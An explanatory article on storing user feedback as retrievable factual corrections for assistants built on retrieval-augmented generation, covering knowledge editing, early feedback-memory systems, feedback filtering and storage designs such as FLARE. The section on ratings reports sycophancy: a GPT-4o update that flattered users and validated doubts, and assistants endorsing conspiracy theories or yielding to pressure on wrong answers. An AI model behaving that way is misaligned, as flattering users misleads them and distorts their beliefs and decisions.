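# Turning user feedback into retrievable factual corrections for deployed language-model assistants

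## How an assistant's answers can change while its model stays fixed

An AI assistant, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions about a product, writes its replies using a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Many operators let users rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down and comment on it. Some comments contain a fact that the assistant lacked or got wrong, such as that the refund period is now 14 days, that the export button has moved, or that a feature exists only in the paid edition. An operator can store such a fact as a short entry, called a *correction record*, where the assistant searches before answering. The next customer who asks can then get the corrected answer without any change to the language model. Research prototypes of this arrangement date from 2021 and 2022, and at least one company used it in its products by 2026.

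### What a model draws on when it answers

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn an input into an output. During training, developers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a vast body of text well. This encodes much of the text's factual content in the weights, but nobody can look up a particular fact, such as a refund policy, by reading them. After training, the operator normally freezes the weights and serves the same model to everyone.

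The *context* is the text that the model receives for one reply. It contains the operator's standing instructions (the *standing prompt*), the conversation so far, the user's question and any documents that other software has added. A fact in the context can change that reply, but it has no effect on the next conversation unless something supplies it again.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of supplying it again. The operator keeps a *retrieval corpus*, a collection of documents outside the model, and software searches it for each question and puts the best passages into the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I get my money back after three weeks?" A typical system then works like this:

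1. **Preparation.** Long before the question arrives, software cuts the documents into passages. An encoder, which is a smaller neural network, converts each passage into an *embedding*: a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. **Embedding the question.** An encoder converts the customer's question into a list of the same length.
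3. **Search.** Software scores each passage *z* against the question *x*. In the 2020 design the score is the inner product **d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A passage that reads "Purchases are refundable within 30 days" can score well although it shares hardly a word with the question.
4. **Reranking.** A slower and more accurate model takes the question together with each leading candidate and reorders them. The 2020 design had no such step. The commercial assistants that Hazoom, Patel and colleagues describe in *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) pass 60 candidates to it and drop those below a confidence threshold.
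5. **Prompt assembly.** Software pastes the surviving passages into the context beside the question.
6. **Answer.** The language model generates a reply from all of that.

Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, a standard keyword method, BM25, did slightly better than embedding search on a fact-checking task full of names and worse on the other tasks. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems that search again midway through an answer, and others that convert a retrieved document into a small set of extra weights and add them to the model.

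Lewis and colleagues tested how much the corpus controls a model's answers. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date, and asked the same model, with identical weights, who held each post. With the 2016 index, the model named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. With the 2018 index, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time and the 2016 leader 12% of the time.

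In the same test, about three answers in ten were wrong even with the right index in place. The model can also still answer from its weights when it is given retrieved passages. On one standard set of questions, it answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps when the weights encode the right fact but can cause errors when they encode the wrong one. Su and colleagues warn that models may fail to follow retrieved text, especially where it conflicts with what they learned in training.

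### Where a correction can go

An operator who learns that the refund period is 14 days can add that fact to the model's weights, the standing prompt or the corpus.

Retraining is the oldest way to change a model's weights. Engineers turn the correction into training examples, retrain the model, test it and release it. This takes a long time, and the effects are hard to limit, because new examples about refunds can also change answers about other things.

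*Knowledge editing* (also called model editing) aims to change one fact by altering the weights as little as possible, without a full training run. Some methods add a few new parameters and leave the old ones alone, some fine-tune under tight constraints, some train a second network to predict the right alteration, and some locate the parameters that seem to hold the fact and rewrite those. Published success rates were around 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this came from how researchers had tested. The usual tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it generated and cut the output off at the correct length, which left little room for errors to appear. Yang and colleagues instead let the edited models answer freely. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had originally got wrong, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success,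 ranging from 1.2% to 61.1%. Average success fell to about 10% when they applied 1,000 edits one after another, which is more worrying for anyone handling a steady stream of user corrections. The models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

A line in the standing prompt takes effect with the next request, and anyone can read it or delete it. But it goes into every request, including those unrelated to refunds. One line has little effect, but a few thousand make every reply slower and more expensive, and Su and colleagues note that models also get worse at picking out the relevant part of a long input.

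Adding an entry to the corpus can be very simple. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) describes a teaching assistant for students in which an instructor submits a corrected answer through a web interface, and the software appends it to the document store and updates the keyword and embedding indexes. Hazoom and colleagues prefer the corpus to the prompt because changes there stay "local, auditable, and reversible". Unlike text in the prompt, however, a corpus entry enters the context only when the search finds it, so a correction that the search misses has no effect.

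| Where the correction goes | Delay | Reach | Inspection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by retraining | Until the next training run and release | Potentially every answer, including unrelated ones | No readable entry | Train again or restore an older model |
| Weights, by knowledge editing | Short | One fact in intention; often fails when the model answers freely | No readable entry | Hard to undo one edit among many |
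| Standing prompt | Next request | Every request, relevant or not | Plain text | Delete the line |
| Retrieval corpus | Once the index includes the entry | Questions for which the search finds it | Plain text | Delete the entry |

The delays in the table follow from how each method works. Direct measurements are recent because the usual tests of RAG systems keep both the model and the corpus fixed. As Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, these tests don't measure what happens after somebody corrects a mistake.

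Corrections also differ in whom they affect. Many assistants keep a personal memory, a set of notes about one user, such as that they prefer short answers or work in the Lisbon office. These notes can use the same storage and search systems as shared corrections, but they apply only to that user, who is the authority on most of them. A shared correction changes the answers everyone gets. If one customer wrongly insists that the refund period is 60 days, storing that as a shared correction misleads every customer instead of just that one. The rest of the subject concerns shared corrections, and many of its difficulties arise because these corrections affect everyone.

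### The first systems with a memory of feedback

The idea of storing failures and recalling them when a similar case comes up is older than language models. Christopher Riesbeck and Roger Schank wrote about "failure-driven reminding" and dynamic memory in the early 1980s. The idea came back into use around 2021, when retraining a model for every mistake had become too expensive.

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes FBNet, a system that paired a fixed model with a memory and a second, trained model. The fixed model wrote scripts, which are ordered lists of steps towards a goal such as visiting a zoo. It sometimes got the order wrong, for instance by allowing driving before getting into the car. A person would then give a general comment, such as "Get in a car before driving", which FBNet stored with the faulty script. When a similar script turned up later,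 FBNet retrieved the comment and passed it, with the new script, to the second model. This model, called the *corrector*, was trained to turn a general comment into a specific edit, such as inserting a step or swapping two. Crowdworkers supplied 1,542 examples of faulty scripts, comments and repairs for training and testing.

Given the right comment, the corrector produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version trained without comments. Exact matching was a strict standard, since about half of a sample of 50 misses were rewordings or other acceptable repairs. The task was much harder when the system had to retrieve comments from memory. Tandon and colleagues tested this by making near-copies of 72 scripts, for example by replacing a bus with a train, so that the memory would contain useful feedback. Exact matches rose from 6.9% to 16.7%, while perfect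 retrieval would have given 22.2%. With irrelevant comments the corrector scored 3%, no better than with none. FBNet showed that a stored comment could help on a new case, but the test was built to contain such cases and the system needed a specially trained corrector.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, without a separate helper, relying on its ability to follow text in its context. GPT-3 generated its interpretation of each question along with the answer. If someone asked for a word "similar to" *good* and GPT-3 answered with the similar-sounding word *wood*, the user could reply that "similar to" refers to meaning. The system stored the question and the clarification as a pair. When a later question was similar enough to a stored one, the system added the stored clarification to the new question.

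The share of questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98% for word relations and from 77% to 90% for unscrambling words. Results on two sets of moral judgments improved less, from 48.3% to 60.0% and from 34.4% to 45.2%, partly because two situations can call for the same clarification without sharing any words. For example, faking a time sheet and lying to one's parents about a party are both cases of lying to authority, but a plain similarity search tended to miss that connection.

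Madaan and colleagues also tried the standing-prompt approach, adding to every request as many recent clarifications as would fit. It scored 80% on word relations and 91% on unscrambling, no worse on the second task. But it cost about three times as much and soon hit GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Current models accept far longer inputs, though each extra token still costs money.

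These are large gains, but no real user took part. The feedback came from the datasets, and the word questions followed templates, so a handful of clarifications covered most of what the system would see. Clarifications also differ from factual corrections because they explain what the user meant, so a user can give a correct one without knowing the answer. In a side experiment on factual questions, Madaan and colleagues stored the correct answers to questions that GPT-3 had missed and, with each new question, showed it the most similar ones as examples. Accuracy rose as the memory filled. But a question about where John Steinbeck went to college brought up entries on John Mayer and Otto Frank, which suggests that GPT-3 was learning what sort of answer to give more than looking up a corrected fact.

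*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, the early system closest to present practice. TeachMe stored facts as plain English sentences. It showed its reasoning, so a user who saw it conclude that a magnet can pick up a penny could trace the mistake and enter "A magnet cannot attract copper". For each new question, a keyword search retrieved up to five stored sentences, and the frozen model tried to base its answer on them. With simulated users, accuracy on new science questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% in one set and from 73.6% to 75.9% in another. Eight real users, all colleagues of the researchers, corrected the system on five questions, and its score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. These questions were chosen because TeachMe did badly on them.

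Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that TeachMe gave after teaching. In 27 of them, the needed fact was in memory, which held at most about 2,000 sentences, but the search had not found it. Irrelevant facts also caused errors. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon breathe with gills, but it switched its answer to penguins after the search retrieved a sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns.

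User comments can also be used to retrain the model, as in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). Users of a deployed Meta chatbot pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 5–6% of its messages, but people often say in the conversation what went wrong. The paper's method, JUICER, trained one model to detect bad replies and another to rewrite them using the user's complaint, then retrained the chatbot on the rewritten replies. Crowdworkers who chatted with the original rated 33.2% of its replies good, compared with 41.9% after retraining and 45.5% with an added technique that also penalised bad replies.

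Retraining suits complaints like "That's a quick topic change!", which describe a habit and contain no fact to look up. It works poorly for factual corrections, such as a changed refund period. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the retraining loop is long and runs offline, and afterward an operator has no readable entry to check or withdraw. For facts, production systems now use retrieval instead. Hazoom and colleagues, for example, add business users' corrections to the corpora that hold their customers' own documents, without changing the model.

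## Which feedback contains a reusable factual correction

Hazoom and colleagues define an *actionable factual correction* as feedback with enough concrete information to write a reusable factual statement. A customer who presses thumbs-down and writes "the refund period is now 14 days" has provided one, unlike a customer who writes "not helpful." Because a shared record can change every customer's answers, an operator has to decide which comments to record before deciding how to store them.

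### Three tests for a comment

A comment contains a reusable factual correction if it states a fact that is specific enough to write down and that holds for other users. Many comments meet only some of these conditions.

| Comment | States a fact? | Specific enough? | Holds for other users? | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not helpful" | No | No | Unclear | Count it |
| "Too curt" | No, a preference | Yes | Perhaps | Change the standing prompt if many users agree |
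| "It should be vegan", about a pasta recipe | Only about this user | Yes | No | Revise this one answer |
| "In portal v8.2, only a Workspace Owner can reset a colleague's password" | Yes | Yes | Yes, on that version | Write a correction record |

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The original recipe contained no error, so the comment is not a factual correction, though it is easy to mistake for one because it is concrete and the assistant can act on it at once. It belongs at most in that user's personal memory, because a shared record of the request would lead the assistant to suggest vegan pasta to everyone.

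The password restriction is a lightly disguised production case from Hazoom and colleagues. A user asked why an analyst couldn't reset a teammate's password from the admin panel, and the assistant answered that anyone with access to the panel could. The user marked this wrong and explained that in version 8.2 of the portal only the Workspace Owner role can reset passwords, while the Analyst role can only view. The resulting record has a title and two sentences. It includes the version and the roles, which are its *scope*, the conditions under which it holds. Without "v8.2", the record would become false for some users once a new version changed the permissions.

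"Other users" means people whose questions go to the same corpus. An employee's comment that the company's support contract renews in March is a good correction for colleagues but useless to anyone at another company. Hazoom and colleagues keep a separate corpus for each business customer, so such a fact can count as a reusable correction in their system, but it would not in a public chatbot.

The three tests do not check whether a comment is true. "The refund period is 60 days" passes all three even though the figure is wrong, so verifying it is a separate step.

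Researchers who study chat logs usually sort feedback by what the user is doing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya's group. A user can praise the answer, rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong without correcting it, supply a correction, or ask for missing information. Storable facts mostly come from users who supply a correction, although the vegan request falls in that category too. A rephrased question can show that customers use different words from the documentation. A request for missing information can show a gap in the documents, but someone other than the user has to fill it.

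### How little a bare thumb conveys

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down with no comment carries at most one bit of information. It averages a full bit only if both ratings are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if nine ratings in ten are positive. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days, when the true figure could be anything from 1 to 60. Identifying one of 60 values takes almost six bits. Even a thumbs-down that certainly referred to the refund period would rule out only that figure, leaving 59 candidates.

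An operator can't be certain why a customer downvoted a reply. The customer may dislike the policy, the length of the reply or the fact that a machine wrote it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, point out that binary votes don't show which aspect of an output led to the rating. Other feedback buttons can be ambiguous too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public site where AI reviews research papers and users can vote on each review comment or mark it "resolved". Users marked as resolved 41% of the comments they had downvoted, compared with 24% of those they had upvoted. Some were apparently using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

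A user may also give a thumbs-down when the corpus already contains the right fact. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) examines 495 pieces of negative feedback collected over three months on NVInfo, an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions. The software misread what the employee wanted in 5.25% of failures and rewrote the search query badly in 3.2%. In other cases, the right document existed, but the search missed it or the model summarised it poorly. Writing a new record in such a case duplicates what the company already has and leaves the fault in place.

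*ClinQueryAgent* (2026) reports that six of the 14 negatively rated responses examined from a four-month trial of a clinical data assistant came from requests outside the system's scope, such as a practice manager's attempt to edit a user account. These users had a real grievance, but there was no wrong fact to correct.

A thumbs-up can show that a user was content with an answer as a whole at that moment, but it can't confirm each claim in it, least of all claims the user couldn't check, which is often why they asked. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged messages from BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. They rated as good 89.7% of the messages that users had liked, 82.5% of those with no rating, and 53.2% of those that users had flagged as nonsensical. The odds that a message was good were therefore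 about 9 to 1 if it had a like, compared with about 5 to 1 if it had no rating. "Good" here meant good conversation, so these figures are only weak evidence about factual accuracy.

Telling a model only that it is wrong can help within a conversation, because it prompts the model to look again. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, a large model repaired 86.3% of faulty answers when simply asked to improve them and 89.7% when told that something was wrong. For a small model, the figures were 49.2% and 59.5%. The models already had the information they needed to work out the right answer once they looked for an error. A model that has never seen the new refund policy can't correct an answer about it this way, however often users say the answer is wrong.

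### How often users comment, and who they are

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset of remarks people made to ChatGPT during ordinary conversations.

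| Assistant | Source | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant, 372 developers | Nam and colleagues | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Public site for AI paper reviews | *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 2.5% of review comments |
| ChatGPT, remarks within the conversation | Sharma and colleagues, citing WildFeedback | About 4% of conversations |
| Clinical assistant that asked "Was this useful?" | *ClinQueryAgent* | 13% of responses |
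| BlenderBot 3 | Xu and colleagues | 19% of conversations, 31% of users |

Asking users for feedback every time seems to help, though the clinical trial was small (47 ratings on 354 responses) and its users knew they were taking part in a test. Most of the figures count votes, and written comments are rarer. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes FLARE, a system that adds user comments to a company's internal RAG platform. Although the platform was large, a year of use produced only 210 written comments for the test, about four a week.

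Software can also look for feedback in what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of developers' follow-up messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the messages late in long conversations. Their figure is much higher than WildFeedback's partly because they counted rephrased requests. But searching conversations this way produces more complaints than facts. For example, the Google logs include "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and WildFeedback includes "wrong" and "The flow is not natural".

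People who write comments differ from people who don't. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29.0% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to use the buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. The researchers sought out people who gave feedback, most of them young early adopters, so the percentages are probably too high for users in general. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an operator will hear about the errors that experienced users notice and miss many that only beginners encounter.

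When Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback options, it was most often because they didn't know about them. Frik and colleagues, working with eBay, reviewed 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback and found controls that were hard to notice, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain by responding.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for factual corrections, because a user who can't check an answer can't correct it. They then built an interface with six aids aimed at these barriers. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and more detailed feedback with the aids. This suggests that how much usable feedback people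 give depends partly on interface design, although nobody in the study was writing corrections for other people to use.

### Filtering the stream

Reading every comment by hand is slow, so Hazoom and colleagues give the job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a few worked examples in its prompt. For each piece of feedback the model receives:

- the earlier conversation, if there was any, and the user's last question
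- the answer that the user rated and the documents it cited
- the rating, up or down, and the written comment

The surrounding material matters because a comment is often specific only in context. For example, "No, just owners" is nearly a complete record when read with a question about resetting passwords and an answer that says anyone can do it. The filter also accepts thumbs-up events, since a satisfied user may add a useful detail.

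In one pass, the model returns a label for how useful the feedback is, a yes or no on whether it can produce a record, a short reason and, if yes, a title and body for the record. With two separate models, the classifier could approve a comment in which the writer found nothing to extract, and the operator would pay for both. The prompt requires reusable knowledge that the feedback explicitly supports, and it excludes criticism of the answer, so "The assistant was wrong about password resets" is not an acceptable record.

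In 5,000 feedback events from live use, the filter found an actionable correction in 42.3% of those for a chat agent that answers support questions and 21.5% of those for an agent that reads support tickets and suggests next steps. Both rates are surprisingly high given how vague most feedback is elsewhere. This is partly because the users are product specialists and support engineers who know the subject and will need the right answer again. The sample may also have included few votes without comments, which hardly ever contain enough information to write a correction. The rate for tickets may be lower because some feedback applies only to one customer's case, though Hazoom and colleagues don't explain the difference.

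These are shares of feedback, which is itself scarce. If users rated 0.6% of turns, as at Google, and 42.3% of those ratings led to a record, a thousand turns would produce two or three records. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from very different products, but it shows why an operator needs to avoid discarding good comments by mistake.

To check the filter, two people labelled 200 events from seven customers according to whether each contained enough information for a reusable record, and a third settled their disagreements. The filter's decision matched the final label 96.7% of the time, though exactly 200 events would give 96.5% or 97%, so the actual count must differ slightly. If the labelled events resembled the larger sample, a filter that rejected everything would have scored between 58% and 79%, well below this result. But the agreement figure doesn't separate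 missed corrections, which leave old errors in place, from false alarms, which can create new ones. The check also covered only the yes-or-no decision, not whether the title and body were accurate.

Finding feedback in raw conversation is harder. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label every user message in their fully annotated conversations with one of five feedback types or none. It was right 49% of the time. In separating feedback from other messages, it found only 36% of the actual feedback. Newer models would presumably do better, but much of the gap between these results and those of Hazoom and colleagues' filter comes from the task, because the filter starts with an event that a user has already marked as feedback.

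### Do comments help, or are they mostly noise?

Liu and colleagues doubted that the content of user feedback helps much to improve answers. They took 1,000 exchanges in which the user had reacted negatively from each of two public chat collections, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each original request. One answer was based only on the request, and the other also drew on the old answer and the user's complaint. A *reward model*, a network trained to score answers roughly as people would, then compared the two. On one collection, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was not.

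Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 fairly short questions, training on answers that used the complaints worked better than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users, it did worse in all four, and in the worst case the score fell from 51.66 to 31.80. They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

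Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that user feedback is a strong signal and that automated evaluation hides it. Their main experiment used planted errors, so that they knew what a correct repair looked like. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly on code and mathematics, by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model damage each answer in four ways:

- swapping cause and effect
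- leaving out an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits which accounts it deletes
- replacing one name or number with a related wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as turning "true" into "false"

This produced 2,000 damaged answers, each with a simulated user comment that explained the fix. Annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every answer, once with the comment and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

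For natural data, the researchers extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used a model to keep only the feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model kept 47.9%, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. This filter removes requests like the vegan recipe but doesn't check whether a comment states a fact, so the 47.9% isn't comparable with Hazoom and colleagues' 42.3%.

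| Data | Model revising the answer | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases in which the revision with the comment fixed the problem and the revision without it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two unlabeled revisions and chose the better one or declared a tie. The fixed answer was always the correct choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to reward changes of style, and that models were worse at judging repairs they could not have made themselves. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was 87.7% accurate on problems it could fix without help and 72.2% accurate on those it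 could fix only with the comment. If the same happens with reward models, it would explain much of Liu and colleagues' negative result.

The planted-error results are somewhat convincing, but they partly follow from the design. The judge decided whether a problem was fixed by checking the revision against the simulated comment, and the model revising with feedback had read that same comment, so it would be expected to do better. The difficulty is more serious with real conversations, because the test measures whether an answer did what the user asked. If the user was mistaken, a model that obeyed would count as having fixed the problem.

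The claim that judges overlook real corrections is much better supported for planted errors than for real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts on fixes with human annotation. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The same verdicts determine which answers the judge should have preferred, so some of its apparent mistakes at 34% and 54% may be due to wrong verdicts.

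Neither study stored a fact and tested it on a later user's question, so their dispute bears only indirectly on correction records. Both may well understate the value of a comment about company-specific facts. The larger model could fix 86.3% of the planted errors unaided because a careful reader can often spot a bug or a reversed condition. Nobody can deduce a new refund period from the question, so the comment has to supply it, which works only if the comment is true and the filter has removed the requests and complaints around it. The finding about judges also implies that a model that doesn't know the new policy will have trouble recognising a corrected answer, so an operator who uses a model to test answers should show it the correction.

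### Ratings measure satisfaction

Even a perfect record of what users like would be a poor guide to what is true. On April 24 and 25, 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

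The warning signs were hard to see because the usual measurements looked good, and small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's later, fuller explanation was still preliminary. Because the changes were released together, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

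Later work supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. These reactions tracked how likely users were to come back, but optimising for them alone would have overweighted something close to a positive tone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes rare cases in which the assistant validated conspiracy theories and users responded gratefully, with messages such as "you've opened my eyes". Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions.

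Naveed and Fain (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the more accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the ordinary version 4.41 and 4.26. But accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. People may have disliked being contradicted, or how the model did it.

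The same bias affects factual corrections. If an assistant wrongly tells customers that they have 60 days to return a purchase, many will be pleased and some will press thumbs-up. No one will complain until a customer tries to return something after the real deadline, and that customer may complain to the shop instead of rating the assistant's answer. An operator who relies on negative feedback will therefore tend to find the mistakes that annoy people first, and needs another way to find the ones that please them, such as regularly checking answers against the current policy.

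## Storing a correction: a separate record or an edited document

A comment such as "No, just owners" depends on a conversation that the next customer won't have seen, so the person or language model writing the correction record has to add the missing context. The operator also has to choose whether to add the text to the main corpus as a new entry, put it in a separate store for corrections, or edit it into the document that contained the mistake.

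### What a correction record contains

The password restriction that Hazoom and colleagues use as their example shows the parts that a record needs to make sense on its own.

| Part | In the password example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Workspace Owners can reset a colleague's password; Analysts can only view the team | There is nothing to reuse |
| Scope | Version 8.2 of the portal, from the admin panel | The record becomes false for people on other versions |
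| The question it answers | Why can't an analyst reset a teammate's password? | The search may not connect it with later questions |
| Provenance | The feedback, original question, corrected answer, time, customer and responsible owner | Nobody can check where it came from |

The fact and its scope belong in the text that the model reads. Hazoom and colleagues use a title and a body of one to three sentences, sometimes followed by sample questions to help the search. Provenance mainly matters to the people who review the record, so it can go in separate fields.

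Scope is easy to leave out because the person commenting takes it for granted. "The refund period is 14 days" becomes false as soon as the shop changes its policy again, while "For purchases made from 1 March 2026, the refund period is 14 days" at least records when the rule began. But the writer can only include a date or version given in the feedback or conversation, and a model that guesses one creates a new error.

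Keeping each record to one fact also helps. If an entry combines the refund period with the return address, nobody can withdraw the refund period without rewriting the address.

### Three places to put it

Hazoom and colleagues store corrections as new records in the main corpus. These records go through the same search as everything else, so they need no new search software. But each correction has to outrank other material on the same subject, and their customers' corpora have a median of about 450,000 documents.

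A separate feedback store has its own index, which software searches alongside the main one. Corrections there are ranked only against each other, and an operator can switch them all off at once. The software then needs a rule for when a stored correction is similar enough to the new question. A rule that is too loose adds irrelevant corrections to the context, while one that is too strict leaves out useful ones.

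Editing the source document changes the sentence that caused the model's error. The search already finds that document for at least one relevant question, because the user saw the mistake in an answer based on it.

| | New record in the main corpus | Separate feedback store | Edited document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old claim | Stays in the corpus | Stays in the corpus | Disappears from the documents that the editor changes |
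| What the correction competes with in the search | The whole corpus | Other corrections | The whole corpus, but from a document the search already finds |
| Undoing it | Delete the record | Delete the record or switch off the store | Restore the old text without losing later edits |

### FLARE: a store searched in parallel

FLARE, the Intel system described in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, keeps users' corrections apart from the company's documents. It prepares them in periodic batches:

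1. **Adding context.** A language model combines the comment with the conversation around it. In the paper's example, a user asks who the US president is, gets the answer Joe Biden and replies, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump." The model turns this into a full sentence that names the office and ends "as of 2025".
2. **Separating facts from style.** One prompt extracts a factual statement, and another extracts general guidelines on how to answer. The model can leave either one empty.
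3. **Rewriting the question.** The model condenses the user's question, plus anything it needs from the chat history, into a short standalone question. The software stores this with the fact and the guidelines.
4. **Merging.** GPT-4o combines entries that repeat or contradict one another, and a filter drops those that wouldn't improve any answer.
5. **Embedding.** An encoder converts the rewritten question, rather than the fact, into an embedding and adds it to the feedback index.

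When a new question arrives, two more steps run beside the normal search:

6. **Searching.** The software looks for stored questions whose similarity to the new one is at least 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
7. **Injecting.** It puts the matching facts into the context with the other retrieved passages and adds the guidelines to the model's instructions for that reply.

Indexing by question works well when users keep asking the same things, since "How long do I have to return this?" and "What's your refund period?" should get similar embeddings. It works less well for a fact that answers many different questions. A 14-day refund period also determines whether someone can return a gift bought three weeks ago, but that question might score below 0.85 against the stored question.

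Merging comments is also hard when they conflict. If one customer has written 14 days and another 60, GPT-4o can detect the conflict, but the comments alone don't show which is right. FLARE also gives every retrieved comment equal weight, regardless of its age or its author's expertise, which *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* lists as a limitation. An old, doubtful correction can pass the 0.85 cutoff when a recent one from an expert does not.

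The paper reports three tests of FLARE, with a language model as the judge. In the first two, scores run from 1 to 5.

The first test used 68 questions about dialogues from fictional works, chosen so that the model couldn't know the answers from training. The researchers removed 30% of the dialogue text from the system's context, generated feedback from answers based on the full text, and then asked reworded versions of the questions. The average score rose from 4.0 to 5.0, and all but two questions received full marks. The researchers reasonably describe this as mainly a sanity check, since the feedback contained the answers.

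The second test covered events from 2024 and 2025 that were too recent for GPT-4o's training data. The system could search relevant web pages, and people commented on its answers to 70 training questions. On 30 new questions derived from those examples, the average rose from 3.06 to 3.91. One question asked which first-time nominee had become the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting Oscar. The original system named Mikey Madison, while FLARE correctly named Zoe Saldaña. But the stored statement contained several facts, including a list of winners that included Madison and a record equalled by the director Sean Baker.

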